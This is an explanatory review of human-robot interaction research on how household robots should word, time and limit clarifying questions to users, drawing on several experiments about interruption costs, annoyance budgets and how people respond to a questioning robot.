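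Sometimes the user can't answer the obvious question, such as where a lost mug is. Dogan and colleagues have the robot ask about the object instead, such as whether it is clean or what it is made of. The answers can help the robot guess where to look, because a mug full of coffee is unlikely to be in a cupboard. With one of their models, the robot's first guess at the room was right 22% of the time without questions. With at most two questions, it was right 58% of the time when it chose them at random and 72% when it chose them by information gain. The answers came from labels that people had prepared while watching videos of the homes, so the test doesn't show whether someone who has lost a mug remembers if it was clean.

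### How many options to list

KnowNo asks its questions as lists. In *Resolution of Referential Ambiguity in Human-Robot Dialogue Using Dempster-Shafer Theoretic Pragmatics*, Williams and Scheutz note an earlier finding that people prefer a list to a yes-or-no or general question. They hypothesized that this holds only when there are very few options.

In an online test, 30 people imagined telling a robot to "pick up the mug" from a table with several mugs of different colours. The number of mugs varied, and each time people chose between a question that named every mug ("Would you like the red mug or the orange mug?") and "Which mug would you like?"

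| Number of mugs | Preferred the list |
|---|---|
| 2 | 70% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 4 | 13% |
| 5 | 7% |
| 6 | 10% |

The test supports the hypothesis for written questions. Spoken lists may have the same limit, but this is untested because nobody in the experiment heard a list or had to remember one. The researchers measured which wording people liked, so a longer list might still produce more accurate answers.

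A robot can ask about a feature instead of listing every object. In a follow-up study, Williams and Scheutz showed 182 people pictures of two, three or four similar objects and had them choose among questions written by other people and one from their robot. With three or four objects, more than three-quarters of people chose a question about colour, such as "What color mug do you need?", over "Which one do you need?" The choices for three or four objects did not include a full list.

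Naming the possible answers may still help when the user can see the objects. In the campus test, the questions that people found easiest often did this, for example by asking whether the user wanted the red, orange or white book. That is one more option than Williams and Scheutz recommend, but each is a single word and easy to check against the picture. For six mugs in two colours, the robot could ask "The blue ones or the white ones?", which lists only two options, and then narrow the choice further with a second question.

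People also care whether the robot has understood the request. In the first experiment, 80% preferred "Would you like the red mug or the green mug?" to "Do you mean the red mug or the green mug?" The researchers think people preferred the first wording because it shows that the robot knows what the user wants it to do.

### Which question comes first

The task affects what people ask about and in what order. *Task Matters* (Hu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) studied 28 people in pairs, where one person knew the tasks and the other didn't. The learner had to organise a refrigerator and then mix a cocktail according to the other person's habits, and could learn those habits only by asking.

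In the refrigerator task, people mostly asked about places and preferences, such as "Should I put the milk on the top shelf?" In 9 of the 14 sessions, they asked about a preference before asking about other things. In the cocktail task, they asked more about amounts, ingredients and steps, and in 10 of 14 sessions they asked about preferences throughout, in between these other questions.

Putting mugs away is more like organising a refrigerator, because the final arrangement matters more than the order of the steps. A robot that copied these people would first ask "How do you like your mugs arranged?" and then ask about individual mugs. But Hu and colleagues didn't measure how useful the questions were. They also used only one task of each kind, always in the same order, so people may also have changed their approach because they had got to know their partner.

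### Questions that mislead

A robot's question can leave out the right answer. If the robot asks "Cupboard or shelf?" about a mug that the user wants to give away, a careful user will correct it, but a busy one may just choose the cupboard. "Which cupboard does this go in?" sounds open-ended, but it also assumes that the mug belongs in a cupboard. Adding "or somewhere else?" gives the user an easy way to reject the robot's assumption.

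Wording can also suggest an answer. Cakmak and Thomaz found that people ended a question with "right?" when they strongly expected a yes. One participant asked "I can use either hand, right?" after starting to move with the other hand. The researchers propose that robots could use such wording to show how confident they are. But a user who isn't paying attention may agree by mistake to "This goes in the bin, right?" A question such as "Should I keep this mug or throw it away?" gives both answers equal prominence.

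Answers to yes-or-no questions can also leave out conditions. After telling Simon that it could pour cereal in a certain way, one person wrote in the questionnaire that this would work only with a full box. Some participants kept their answers short because they doubted that the robot would understand more. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest that robots should be able to interpret answers such as "sometimes". They also suggest that robots ask after each step of an action. If the robot hangs a mug on a hook and only then asks "Is this right?", a "no" could refer to the hook or to the direction of the handle.

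Even a neutral question can fail if its wording is vague. Kwon and colleagues point out that people may disagree about whether a piece of furniture is "light brown". In their method, a wrong yes-or-no answer permanently removes the right object from the candidates. When they reversed a fifth of the answers in simulation, success fell from 23.7% to 17.1%. A comparable system that asked open questions fell only from 17.5% to 16.9%, because the rest of each longer answer was still correct. When a fifth of the replies to the yes-or-no questions were "I don't know" instead, success fell only to 21.2%, although the robot asked an average of 2.8 questions instead of 2.2. An unsure user therefore does less harm by saying so than by guessing, provided that the robot accepts "I don't know" as an answer.

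## Choosing the moment and reducing the number of questions

A question about a mug may take only a few seconds to answer, but someone who is measuring flour has to stop, answer, and then remember how many cups are already in the bowl. They may lose count, or be irritated even if they don't. Researchers time the answers, look for errors by giving people a second task to do at the same time, and use questionnaires to measure irritation and the effort of getting back to work, but these measures don't always give consistent results.

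### What an interruption costs

In *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023), Mannem, Macke and colleagues had 30 people walk to one of four stations in a room while remembering ten related words, such as cities or fruits. At the station, they wrote the words down with a pen that a robot had fetched. Each station needed a different pen, so the robot asked the person where they were going. After one round without a question, each person did 15 rounds in which the researchers varied the question's wording, the distance between person and robot, and whether the robot asked at the start or in the middle of the walk.

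The robot's questions hardly affected people's memory. People recalled 75.3% of the words in the round without a question, and an average of between 74.9% and 75.8% for each distance, timing and wording of the question. The only statistically significant difference was that 95.7% of the words people wrote down were correct when the robot asked from 5 metres away, compared with 97.9% without a question. The researchers made 27 comparisons of this kind, so chance alone would produce about one significant result.

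But people rated the robot as less helpful whenever it asked, often by less than one point on a five-point scale. They found it significantly more distracting only when it asked from 5 metres away or asked the open question "What station are you going to?" The robot spoke at the same volume at every distance, so people may have had trouble hearing it from 5 metres. Because a hidden operator was steering the robot, it brought the right pen whatever they answered. The questions therefore never visibly improved its help, which may partly explain the lower helpfulness ratings.

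The timing made no measurable difference. However, both moments fell within the same short walk, so the result gives little evidence about whether a robot should wait until someone has finished a task such as measuring flour.

### During the task or afterwards

The study of *EgoAsk* compared timings that were further apart. Eighteen people tidied five objects in each of three rounds in a laboratory furnished as a home, wearing smart glasses that let the robot see what they were handling. In one round, they decided what to tell the robot about the objects. In another, the robot asked questions after they had finished and moved away from the table. In the third, it asked while they were tidying. It could ask at most three questions per object. The table gives average ratings from 1 to 7, where higher is worse, and the number of people who liked each version best.

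| | User decides what to teach | Questions afterwards | Questions during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 |
| Keeping track of what the robot still needs to know | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Having to think back to how they handled an object | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |
| Ranked first | 2 people | 5 people | 11 people |

Overall workload did not differ significantly, but the kind of effort differed. When the robot asked questions, people no longer had to work out what information it needed, and when it asked during the task, they had less to recall. The evidence that questions during the task were more disruptive is weak, because the interruption ratings did not differ significantly across the three versions. The preference for them is also uncertain. Of the 16 people who ranked one of the two questioning versions first, 11 chose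 questions during the task and 5 chose the other version. If both were equally popular, a split at least this uneven would happen about 21% of the time.

In interviews, people who liked questions during the task said they could answer while looking at the object. One person who preferred to wait wanted to answer "afterwards, in a comfortable place". Another participant liked the idea of being asked during the task but had already moved on to other objects while the robot was still asking about the first. A slow robot can therefore have the drawbacks of both timings, interrupting people and making them think back. The researchers suggest checking, just before the robot speaks, that the question still fits what the person is doing.

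Most participants were undergraduates, and they had to pretend the objects were their own. The researchers didn't measure how long people took to resume tidying or whether their answers were accurate. In the "afterwards" version, people also answered all the questions in one batch, away from the table, so the delay may not be the only reason they had more to recall.

### Judging whether someone is free

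A robot can also estimate from a person's behaviour and surroundings whether it is a good moment to interrupt. For *Robot Classification of Human Interruptibility and a Study of Its Effects*, Banerjee, Silva and Chernova (2018) built a mobile robot that combines social cues from the person with information about nearby objects. In a kitchen, for example, a knife and a half-chopped onion would suggest that someone is busy. The researchers compared programs that judge each moment separately with programs that also consider the preceding moments. The most accurate and robust was a Latent-Dynamic Conditional Random Field, a statistical model that labels a sequence of observations using hidden intermediate states.

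In *Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior*, Banerjee, Silva and colleagues (2018) also tested the robot with people doing a mock factory assembly job. For comparison, the robot interrupted some participants at random moments and others when a hidden human observer judged the time was right. The robot's own estimates were accurate and let it interrupt at more appropriate times. But people kept up their performance despite interruptions, much as they did in the memory task, so good timing may matter more for how people feel about the robot than for how well they work.

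The robot in *When Should Robots Intervene?* (2026) uses a simpler signal. If a user who was facing away turns towards the robot without speaking, it says something like "I can come if you want". It also offers help at points in the task where people may need it, and otherwise keeps its distance unless the user asks for help. This signal could mislead the robot in a small kitchen, where someone might turn towards it only to reach the fridge behind it.

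Users can also set the times when a robot may ask questions. In *Designing Robots to Support Parent-Child Connections* (2026), some family members reacted badly when a robot started an interaction. The researchers couldn't tell whether people objected to the robot taking the initiative or to its timing, because the robot followed a fixed script. They suggest that families tell the robot when prompts are helpful and how often it may start an interaction. A robot can follow a rule such as "no questions during homework" without interpreting anyone's posture.

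### Looking before asking

A robot that opens cupboards to avoid asking a question needs to know when to stop looking. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* works out when software should stop searching old records for a missing detail and ask a person instead, and the same reasoning applies to a robot searching a kitchen.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the kitchen contains a clue to where a mug belongs, and that each look finds the clue half the time if it exists. The first look has a 30% chance of success. Each failed look makes it more likely that there is no clue, so the chance of success falls to 21% on the second look, 14% on the third and 8% on the fourth.

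How many times to search before asking depends on the penalty for getting the person's attention. In the researchers' example with these probabilities, the penalty is 0.1 for a search, 1 for an answer and 1 for each period of delay, and the person is free in half of the periods. If the penalty for getting their attention is 1.5 or less, the software should ask immediately and keep searching while it waits. At 3 it should search once before asking, and at 8 it should search three times. A robot should therefore open more cupboards before asking if its owner is on the phone than if the owner is standing beside it.

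### Remembering answers and habits

A robot that remembers answers doesn't have to ask the same question twice. *EgoAsk* stores each answer with its conditions. For example, it records "I only use this cup for water" as applying to one person and one cup, and it keeps the word "only".

1. It lists household jobs that involve the object, such as washing a cup or choosing one for a drink.
2. A language model suggests what personal information could change how the robot does those jobs.
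3. The software removes anything the robot already knows and postpones questions that the user recently skipped.
4. The model scores each remaining question from 0 to 2 for its connection to what the user is doing, and from 0 to 2 for its usefulness later.
5. The software multiplies the two scores. The robot asks the question with the highest product, or waits if every product is 0.

A question about what someone drinks from a cup could score 4 while they are drinking from it and 0 while they are folding laundry.

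A wrong memory can do more damage than a missing one. If the user says "that goes on the shelf" about one mug and the robot records it as a rule for all mugs, it will keep making the same mistake without asking. In the study, the robot replied "Okay, I've remembered it", and one participant complained that this didn't reveal what it had remembered. A specific reply such as "I'll keep the blue mug on the shelf" would let the user correct any mistake.

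Aliasghari and Nejat's system, PARAssist, uses past behaviour instead of stored answers. Its household version draws on the user's actions over the past five minutes, their activities over the past week and their last five requests. The researchers tested it with videos of a user who said "help me with the laundry" after earlier asking for help with high, low or heavy objects. PARAssist most often suggested taking a piece of clothing from the top of the dryer when the earlier requests involved high objects, picking up a sock when they involved low ones, and fetching the detergent when they involved heavy ones.

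At least one of the robot's top two suggestions suited both the user's history and the job in 29 of 30 trials. The user still has to choose or confirm one. The robot took about a minute on average to produce its suggestions, long enough for the user to have picked up the sock themselves. With less reasoning it took 20 to 24 seconds, but it produced a suitable suggestion in only 25 of the 30 trials. The researchers have not yet tested how users respond to the suggestions.

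### Carrying on while a question waits

If the robot has to ask about a mug, it can put the mug aside and continue with the plates. This reduces the time it spends waiting, but it can lead to more questions.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* gives an example in which a single search has a 50% chance of finding the answer and carries a penalty of 0.1. Getting the person's attention, receiving an answer and each period of delay each carry a penalty of 1, and the person is free half the time. Software with nothing else to do should search first, and it then needs an answer from the person 50% of the time. If it has one other job left, it should ask immediately and do that job while it waits, because a search would delay the job. In that case, the person has to answer 75% of the time.

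With one job left, asking immediately is only slightly better than searching first, with an expected cost of 3.55 compared with 3.60. Searching first would be better if the cost of getting the person's attention were above 1.1 instead of 1. The time a household robot spends searching a cupboard rarely matters, so an owner who dislikes interruptions can reasonably set the attention cost higher.

### An annoyance budget

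The methods so far weigh each question when it comes up. A robot can instead work within a fixed budget, which also accounts for the tenth question of the day being more annoying than the first. Gucsi, Tarapore and colleagues, in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, tried this with a simulated office robot in 2020. They calculated a user's total annoyance with a formula from a 2004 doctoral thesis:

annoyance = (10 − w) + (1 − α^S) / (1 − α), where α = 1.26 − 0.05w

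Here w is the user's willingness to answer questions, from 0 to 10. S is the total effort of the questions so far, with each earlier question counting 5% less for every question asked since. If every question takes one unit of effort, the formula gives these totals.

| User's willingness | After 3 questions | After 10 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.6 | 30.7 |
| 5 | 7.9 | 13.3 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 3.7 |

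With a budget of 14, the robot could ask the least willing user three questions and the moderately willing one eleven. The most willing user's annoyance never rises above 4.2, so the budget would never stop the robot from asking that user a question. The annoyance from older questions fades only as the robot asks new ones, so a night without questions doesn't lower it. A household version should probably let annoyance fade with time as well.

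Choosing questions within a budget is a *knapsack problem*, named after the puzzle of packing the most valuable items into a bag with a weight limit. Each question is an item, its annoyance is its weight, and the uncertainty it would remove is its value. Suppose the budget is 4, one question about mugs has a value of 6 and a weight of 3, and two smaller questions each have a value of 4 and a weight of 2. The robot should ask the two smaller ones, for a total value of 8.

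Gucsi and colleagues estimated the value of a question using three programs that fill in missing preferences from known ones. The more the programs disagreed about what a user would want, the more uncertainty a question could remove. The robot either chose all its questions at once or asked one, updated its estimates and chose again. Asking one at a time produced more accurate estimates and usually took 3 to 6 questions per user, compared with 7 to 11 when the robot chose them all at once. Each answer can make some of the remaining questions unnecessary, but a robot that chooses all its questions in advance can't adjust for this.

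All the users in this test were simulated, so the test doesn't show whether the formula matches how annoyed real people get. A robot with a fixed budget of questions could also use them all up on cutlery in the morning, then be unable to ask in the afternoon about throwing something away. It would need to save some questions for cases where a mistake would be hard to undo.

### Several questions for one person

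One robot may have several questions waiting at once, or several machines may need answers from the same person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* proves that no priority score based on each job alone always gives the best order for asking them.

The researchers' example has three jobs, which could be putting away a lunchbox, a vase and a chipped mug. The lunchbox is the most urgent, and the robot has a 75% chance of finding out where it goes by looking. The vase is less urgent, and the robot has a 10% chance of finding out where it goes the same way. The mug is the least urgent, but only the owner can decide what to do with it. The owner answers one question at a time.

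If the robot has questions about only the lunchbox and the vase, it should ask about the lunchbox first. Once it also has a question about the mug, it should ask about the vase first and look for the lunchbox's place in the meantime. It will probably find the place itself, so the owner will be free to answer the question about the mug. If it asked about the lunchbox first, the questions about the vase and the mug would probably both have to wait.

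Finding the exact best order takes too much computing when there are many jobs, so the researchers estimate how much delay each pair of jobs causes by sharing one person. If neither job can continue without an answer and the person is free half the time, the second job waits an extra two periods on average. In 864 simulated cases with three or four jobs, this method's total penalty was within 0.07% of the lowest possible on average. It was 18% to 31% lower than the penalty from three simple rules, one of which was to always ask.

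The researchers also tried it with language-model agents choosing suppliers. When the person was free only a quarter of the time and searching was expensive, the agents asked 3.0 questions per set of four jobs, compared with 4.0 under a version that ignored how questions delay each other. When the person was always free, with searching still expensive, both versions asked all four questions. A script stood in for the person and answered at most one question per period. Someone at home can often answer several in a row, as most people preferred to do in the study by Kwon and colleagues, so the order of the questions would then matter less.

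### When to ask about the dishes

Just after the user says "put the dishes away" is a good time for the robot to ask a question, because the user is already talking to it. But the robot should look at the rack and into the cupboards first. At the start, it makes sense to ask only about what the job includes or about rules that cover many objects.

Other questions can wait while the robot puts away the plates. It can ask them when the user comes over or turns towards it, from close enough to be heard easily. If nobody is free, it can save them until the end.

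| Question | When to ask | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Should I do the soaking pan as well?" | Before starting | The answer changes what the job is |
| "How do you like your mugs arranged?" | Before starting, if the cupboards hold no clue | One answer covers several mugs |
| "Should I keep this chipped mug or throw it away?" | During the task, when the user is free, or at the end | The mug can stay on the counter, but throwing it away may be final |
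| "Where does this serving dish go?" | During the task, after looking | The robot can put other things away while it waits |
| "Where do the bowls go?" | Never, if matching bowls are already in a cupboard | The robot can see the answer |
| "Should I wash this greasy plate first?" | Never | The robot should know this without help |
| "Whose mug is this?" | Never, if all the mugs go in one cupboard | The answer wouldn't change what the robot does |

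The robot also shouldn't repeat a question the user answered last week, unless something suggests the answer is out of date. If the user said the glasses go in the cupboard above the sink, but that cupboard now holds tins, the robot can reasonably ask again.

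## How people respond to frequent questions

KnowNo's robot arm needed help in 92% of its food-sorting tasks, and the ADAPT robot that checked with the user before every action asked 22 questions over one breakfast. Simulated users answered all of these requests, so the figures don't show whether a person would tolerate so many. Most of the evidence about real people comes from experiments in which someone teaches a robot or a program something new. People in these experiments usually preferred a learner that asked questions, though some disliked constant questioning.

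### Teaching with and without questions

Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, had 24 people teach simple concepts to Simon, the humanoid that later asked about pouring cereal. The teaching material was a set of 24 paper pieces of different shapes, colours and sizes. The person placed two pieces together, one above the other, and told Simon whether the pair was, for example, a "house". A house had a pink triangle on top and a square below, and nothing else about the pieces mattered. Each person taught four concepts, one under each of these regimes:

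- *No questions.* The person chose every example and could test Simon by asking it to classify a pair.
- *Constant questions.* Simon asked for a particular change after every example, such as "Can you replace the bottom piece with a large pink circle?"
- *Conditional questions.* Simon asked only if the last example had taught it nothing, or if more than 80% of the possible pairs would teach it nothing.
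- *Questions on invitation.* Simon asked only when the person said "Simon, do you have any questions?"

Everyone started with the no-question regime, and the researchers varied the order of the other three. People could ignore a question. They stopped teaching when they thought Simon had learned the concept or was no longer making progress.

The task is harder than it looks because each pair has six features (the colour, shape and size of each piece), and any of them may matter. After one correct example, 2⁶ = 64 rules are still possible. A yes-or-no answer can at best halve that number, so the teacher may have to supply six more well-chosen examples. Simon kept track of the remaining rules and asked about a pair that split them most evenly. If eight rules remained, it would choose a pair that fit four of them over one that fit six. Without Simon's questions, the teacher has to find such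 pairs and remember which features have already been checked.

When the robot Simon asked no questions, only 6 of the 24 people taught it the exact concept. In all three conditions where it asked questions, Simon ended up more accurate and needed fewer examples to learn the exact concept. These three conditions did not differ significantly, so asking constantly had no measurable learning advantage over asking only when invited. A harder concept might have revealed a difference.

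Simon learned from fewer examples when it asked questions, but teaching it took no less time. When it asked nothing, people overestimated how much it had learned and stopped too early. They underestimated its progress when it did ask, and kept teaching after it had found the right rule. People could infer from a question that Simon was still unsure about something, but they got no signal when it had finished learning.

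People also rated Simon as more intelligent when it asked questions. Some said the questions were relevant or covered combinations they had forgotten. Several people noticed that some questions were not useful, but overall the questions still improved people's opinion of Simon.

A later experiment produced a similar pattern without a robot. In *Active Learning Improves the Teacher's Experience* (2022), Reynaud, Ribeiro and Martins de Matos had 20 people teach a chat program to recognise three kinds of object by showing it pictures and typing messages. Each person taught one version that only responded and one that also asked questions when it was unsure enough.

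| | Program doesn't ask | Program asks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in the final test | 73% | 87% |
| Messages typed by all the teachers | 532 | 688 |
| Difficulty of teaching (1 to 5) | 2.30 | 2.40 |
| Clear idea of what the program knew (1 to 5) | 3.70 | 4.25 |
| Apparent intelligence (1 to 5) | 3.50 | 4.00 |
| Enjoyment (1 to 5) | 4.35 | 4.55 |
| Teachers who said they alone had control | 80% | 25% |

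The teachers typed 29% more messages to the program that asked, yet they found it about equally difficult to teach, and 17 of the 20 preferred it. Most of them also thought it had learned faster. The extra messages were probably easy to write, since about 100 of the 156 just confirmed something, judging from the researchers' breakdown. Outright rejections became rarer. The program usually guessed right, so people often only had to agree. They might have been less patient with a program that guessed badly.

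### Who controls the conversation

The two experiments differ in how much people minded giving up control. Simon's teachers rated control from 1 (all theirs) to 7 (all Simon's). When Simon asked questions constantly, the average was 4.46, slightly on Simon's side of the midpoint, and teachers felt significantly less in control than in any other condition. Some felt bombarded by questions or felt they played only a minor part in the lesson. Others liked having less to do, including one who said it was "really easy because I didn't have to think".

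Cakmak and colleagues warn that a teacher who lets the robot lead may stop keeping track of what the robot knows, and then can't contribute good examples of their own. For example, an owner who answers one question after another about mugs may never think to mention that one of them holds pencils.

The researchers also asked people to choose between conditional questions and questions on invitation. Sixteen of the 24 chose invitation, mainly for the extra control, and eight chose conditional questions, which they found less work and more balanced. If people had no real preference, a split at least this uneven would happen about 15% of the time. Even if two-thirds of all people prefer invitation, a sample of 24 would show a statistically significant majority only about one time in four.

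Each regime was always paired with the same concept, and some people based their ratings of a regime on how intuitive they found the concept, so they may have been choosing between the concepts as well. Constant questions weren't an option in the choice, so the two-thirds majority doesn't show how many people would choose invitation over a robot that asks every time.

The teachers in Reynaud and colleagues' study also felt less in control when the program asked questions, but 55% said control was shared and only 20% said the program had it. Most people therefore seem willing to share control with a learner. The program asked only when its uncertainty was high, whereas Simon's constant questions came after every example, whether or not the questions were useful.

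Some of Simon's teachers complained that inviting questions took longer, and some forgot to do it, in which case Simon learned much as it had without questions. A household robot that waits for an invitation could make the same avoidable mistakes as one that never asks. Cakmak and colleagues conclude that the best arrangement probably depends on the user. They suggest that people who know how to teach invite questions, and that robots use conditional questions with beginners, who are more likely to give examples that teach the robot nothing.

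### Which questions people answer

People answered a larger share of Simon's questions when it asked constantly than when it asked conditionally or by invitation. Cakmak and colleagues had expected people to answer a larger share when Simon asked less often.

The usefulness of the questions may explain this. Simon could ask for only one piece to be changed at a time. If the pair it wanted differed in both pieces, it first had to ask about an intermediate pair, which it could often classify already. These useless questions made up a larger share of the questions under the other two regimes. In the conditional regime, for example, Simon often waited until few useful pairs were left, and those were less likely to be one change away. Some people became suspicious and tested Simon on the intermediate pair instead of telling it the answer, which counted as declining the question.

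Most of the conditional questions that people declined were useless. Among useful questions, people declined a larger share under the constant regime, as the original hypothesis predicts. Constant questioning may therefore make people less willing to answer useful questions, while useless questions discourage them under any regime. If a household robot asks where the bowls go while facing a cupboard full of matching bowls, the user may be less willing to answer when it later asks about the chipped mug.

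The researchers also recommend that a robot either take or give up control early and then keep to that arrangement. With conditional or invited questions, Simon said little at the beginning, so its later questions may have interrupted a plan the person was already following. A robot in a new home has good reason to ask most of its questions in the first few days, which would fit this advice, but Simon's lessons were too short to test it.

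An informative question can still be hard to answer if it is unrelated to the one before. Racca, Oulasvirta and Kyrki (2019) argue in *Teacher-Aware Active Robot Learning* that a robot that always asks about whatever it is least sure of can slow its teacher down or cause more wrong answers, which then spoil what it learns. They compared three ways of choosing questions with 26 people and a NAO, a small humanoid robot. The first picked the question the robot was most uncertain about, the second took account of how questions followed on from each other to reduce the person's workload, and the third combined the two.

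The combination was a good compromise between how well the robot learned and the person's perceived workload. Racca's doctoral dissertation, *Teacher-Learner Interaction for Robot Active Learning* (2020), adds that the choice of strategy affected people's workload, error rates and response times. It also points out that the most efficient questions assume a teacher who is always available and never wrong.

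Suppose a kitchen robot is most unsure about a mug, then a frying pan, then another mug. Asking in that order makes the user think about mugs, switch to pans and switch back. Asking about both mugs first delays the question about the pan, but the user can answer the second mug question while still thinking about the first. Grouping questions this way may reduce the user's effort without reducing the number of questions.

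### Competence and trust

Asking for help shows that a robot can't do something alone, which could make people think less of it. Simon and the chat program seemed more intelligent when they asked questions, but both were learners, and people expect learners to ask. They don't have the same expectation of a robot sold as able to do the dishes.

Cameron, Loh and colleagues (2016), in *Robot-stated limitations but not intentions promote user assistance*, showed 364 people one of four 90-second videos in which a wheeled robot guides a visitor to a laboratory. The robot can't press the lift buttons, so in every video it asks the visitor to press them. In some, it also mentions its limits, with remarks such as "I can't quite reach the buttons". In some, it mentions its purpose, for example that pressing the button will call the lift.

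When the robot mentioned its limits, people liked it more, and their average rating rose from 3.24 to 3.77 out of 5. They also found it much clearer why, when and how the visitor should help. Their average rating of how unclear this was fell from 3.52 to 1.87 out of 7. Their willingness to use the robot rose slightly, from 4.26 to 4.57 out of 7. In the analysis, this rise was explained by liking the robot more, not by the clearer requests. Mentioning the purpose had no significant effect on willingness, and it made the requests seem less clear when the robot didn't also mention its limits.

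None of the wordings changed how much people trusted the robot's honesty or competence. The researchers suggest that trust may have had little room to rise because the robot did everything else correctly. The robot that admitted its limits was also friendlier, telling the visitor "good thing you're here to do that for me", so the politeness may have mattered as much as the admission. Participants only watched someone else press a button, which took very little effort.

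The result gives modest support for having the robot explain why it is asking where to put the dishes, as in "I can't reach the top shelf. Where should these go instead?" It doesn't show how people would feel about hearing the same explanation repeatedly.

*VADER* (2024) compared a control version with a robot system that could ask a person for help. People felt more able to help successfully when the robot asked, but they rated the system as less timely than the control, probably because it took longer to decide to ask. A robot that spends a minute deciding whether to ask may therefore lose some of the goodwill that a well-chosen question would create.

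In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people who answered a chat assistant's clarifying questions felt better understood, were more satisfied and saw less need to double-check its work. But their trust in the assistant did not differ significantly, nor did their ratings of how useful its responses were (an average of 5.6 with questions and 5.4 without). Feeling less need to check a robot's work could be risky, because asking about one mug doesn't make its decisions about the other mugs more reliable.

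### Questions during a chore

People's preference for robot learners that ask questions may not carry over to chores, particularly when the user can't see that the answer made a difference. A person teaching a robot has set time aside for it and can see from a good question that the lesson is working, while someone who tells a robot to put the dishes away usually wants to do something else. In the pen-fetching experiment by Mannem and colleagues, participants wanted a service and had nothing to teach, and they rated the robot as less helpful whenever it asked.

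Even for teaching, the effect of the number of questions is uncertain, because other things changed with it. Simon's regimes differed in how often it asked, who decided when it asked, and how many of its questions were useful. Reynaud and colleagues compared asking some questions with asking none. *EgoAsk* varied when a robot asked, and Kwon and colleagues, in their second study, varied the gaps between three questions. No published experiment with people appears to have varied only how many questions a household robot asks while it does the same chore equally well each time.

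No study appears to compare how much a question and a mistake annoy the same person during a chore, so it is hard to tell whether KnowNo asks too often. In its kitchen trial, KnowNo asked roughly 2.7 questions for every wrong plan that a question corrected. Those questions are worthwhile if a mistake bothers the owner five times as much as a question. If a mistake bothers the owner only twice as much, perhaps because fixing it means moving a bowl to another shelf, the owner would be better off with a robot that never asks.

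The closest evidence comes from *Is That Clear?*, where people rated responses with a mistake 0.35 points less useful than correct ones, on average, while clarifying questions did not significantly change the usefulness ratings. But people were rating responses on a screen, so the ratings don't measure how annoying it is to leave a pan on the stove to answer a question, or to find that a robot has thrown out a favourite mug.

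Researchers have paid even less attention to repeated questions. *Help, Anyone?* (2016) notes that many experiments on robots asking for help assume that the robot needs help only once, and that people in laboratory trials enjoyed helping successfully once. Simon asked the same people many questions, but the researchers told them that its memory was wiped before each session, so nobody expected it to remember earlier answers. The owner of a household robot would expect it to remember. An owner who explained the blue mug on Monday would probably find a second question about it on Thursday more irritating than a question about a different mug, though none of these experiments tested that.

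Simon also never misheard anyone, because an experimenter listened to each sentence and pressed the matching button. The experimenter also checked the robot's vision and had people move the pieces until the robot saw them correctly. A robot in a noisy kitchen would sometimes have to repeat a question because it hadn't understood the answer. It would then ask more often than planned, with no benefit to the user from the extra question.

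All these experiments involved short encounters with an unfamiliar machine, and no study appears to have followed people for weeks while a household robot asked them about chores. Novelty could make people more tolerant at first, since several of Simon's teachers found its questions entertaining. But a robot that remembers the answers should also need to ask less over time. An owner might accept thirty questions on the first day if there were hardly any by the second week, but resent three a day for a year.
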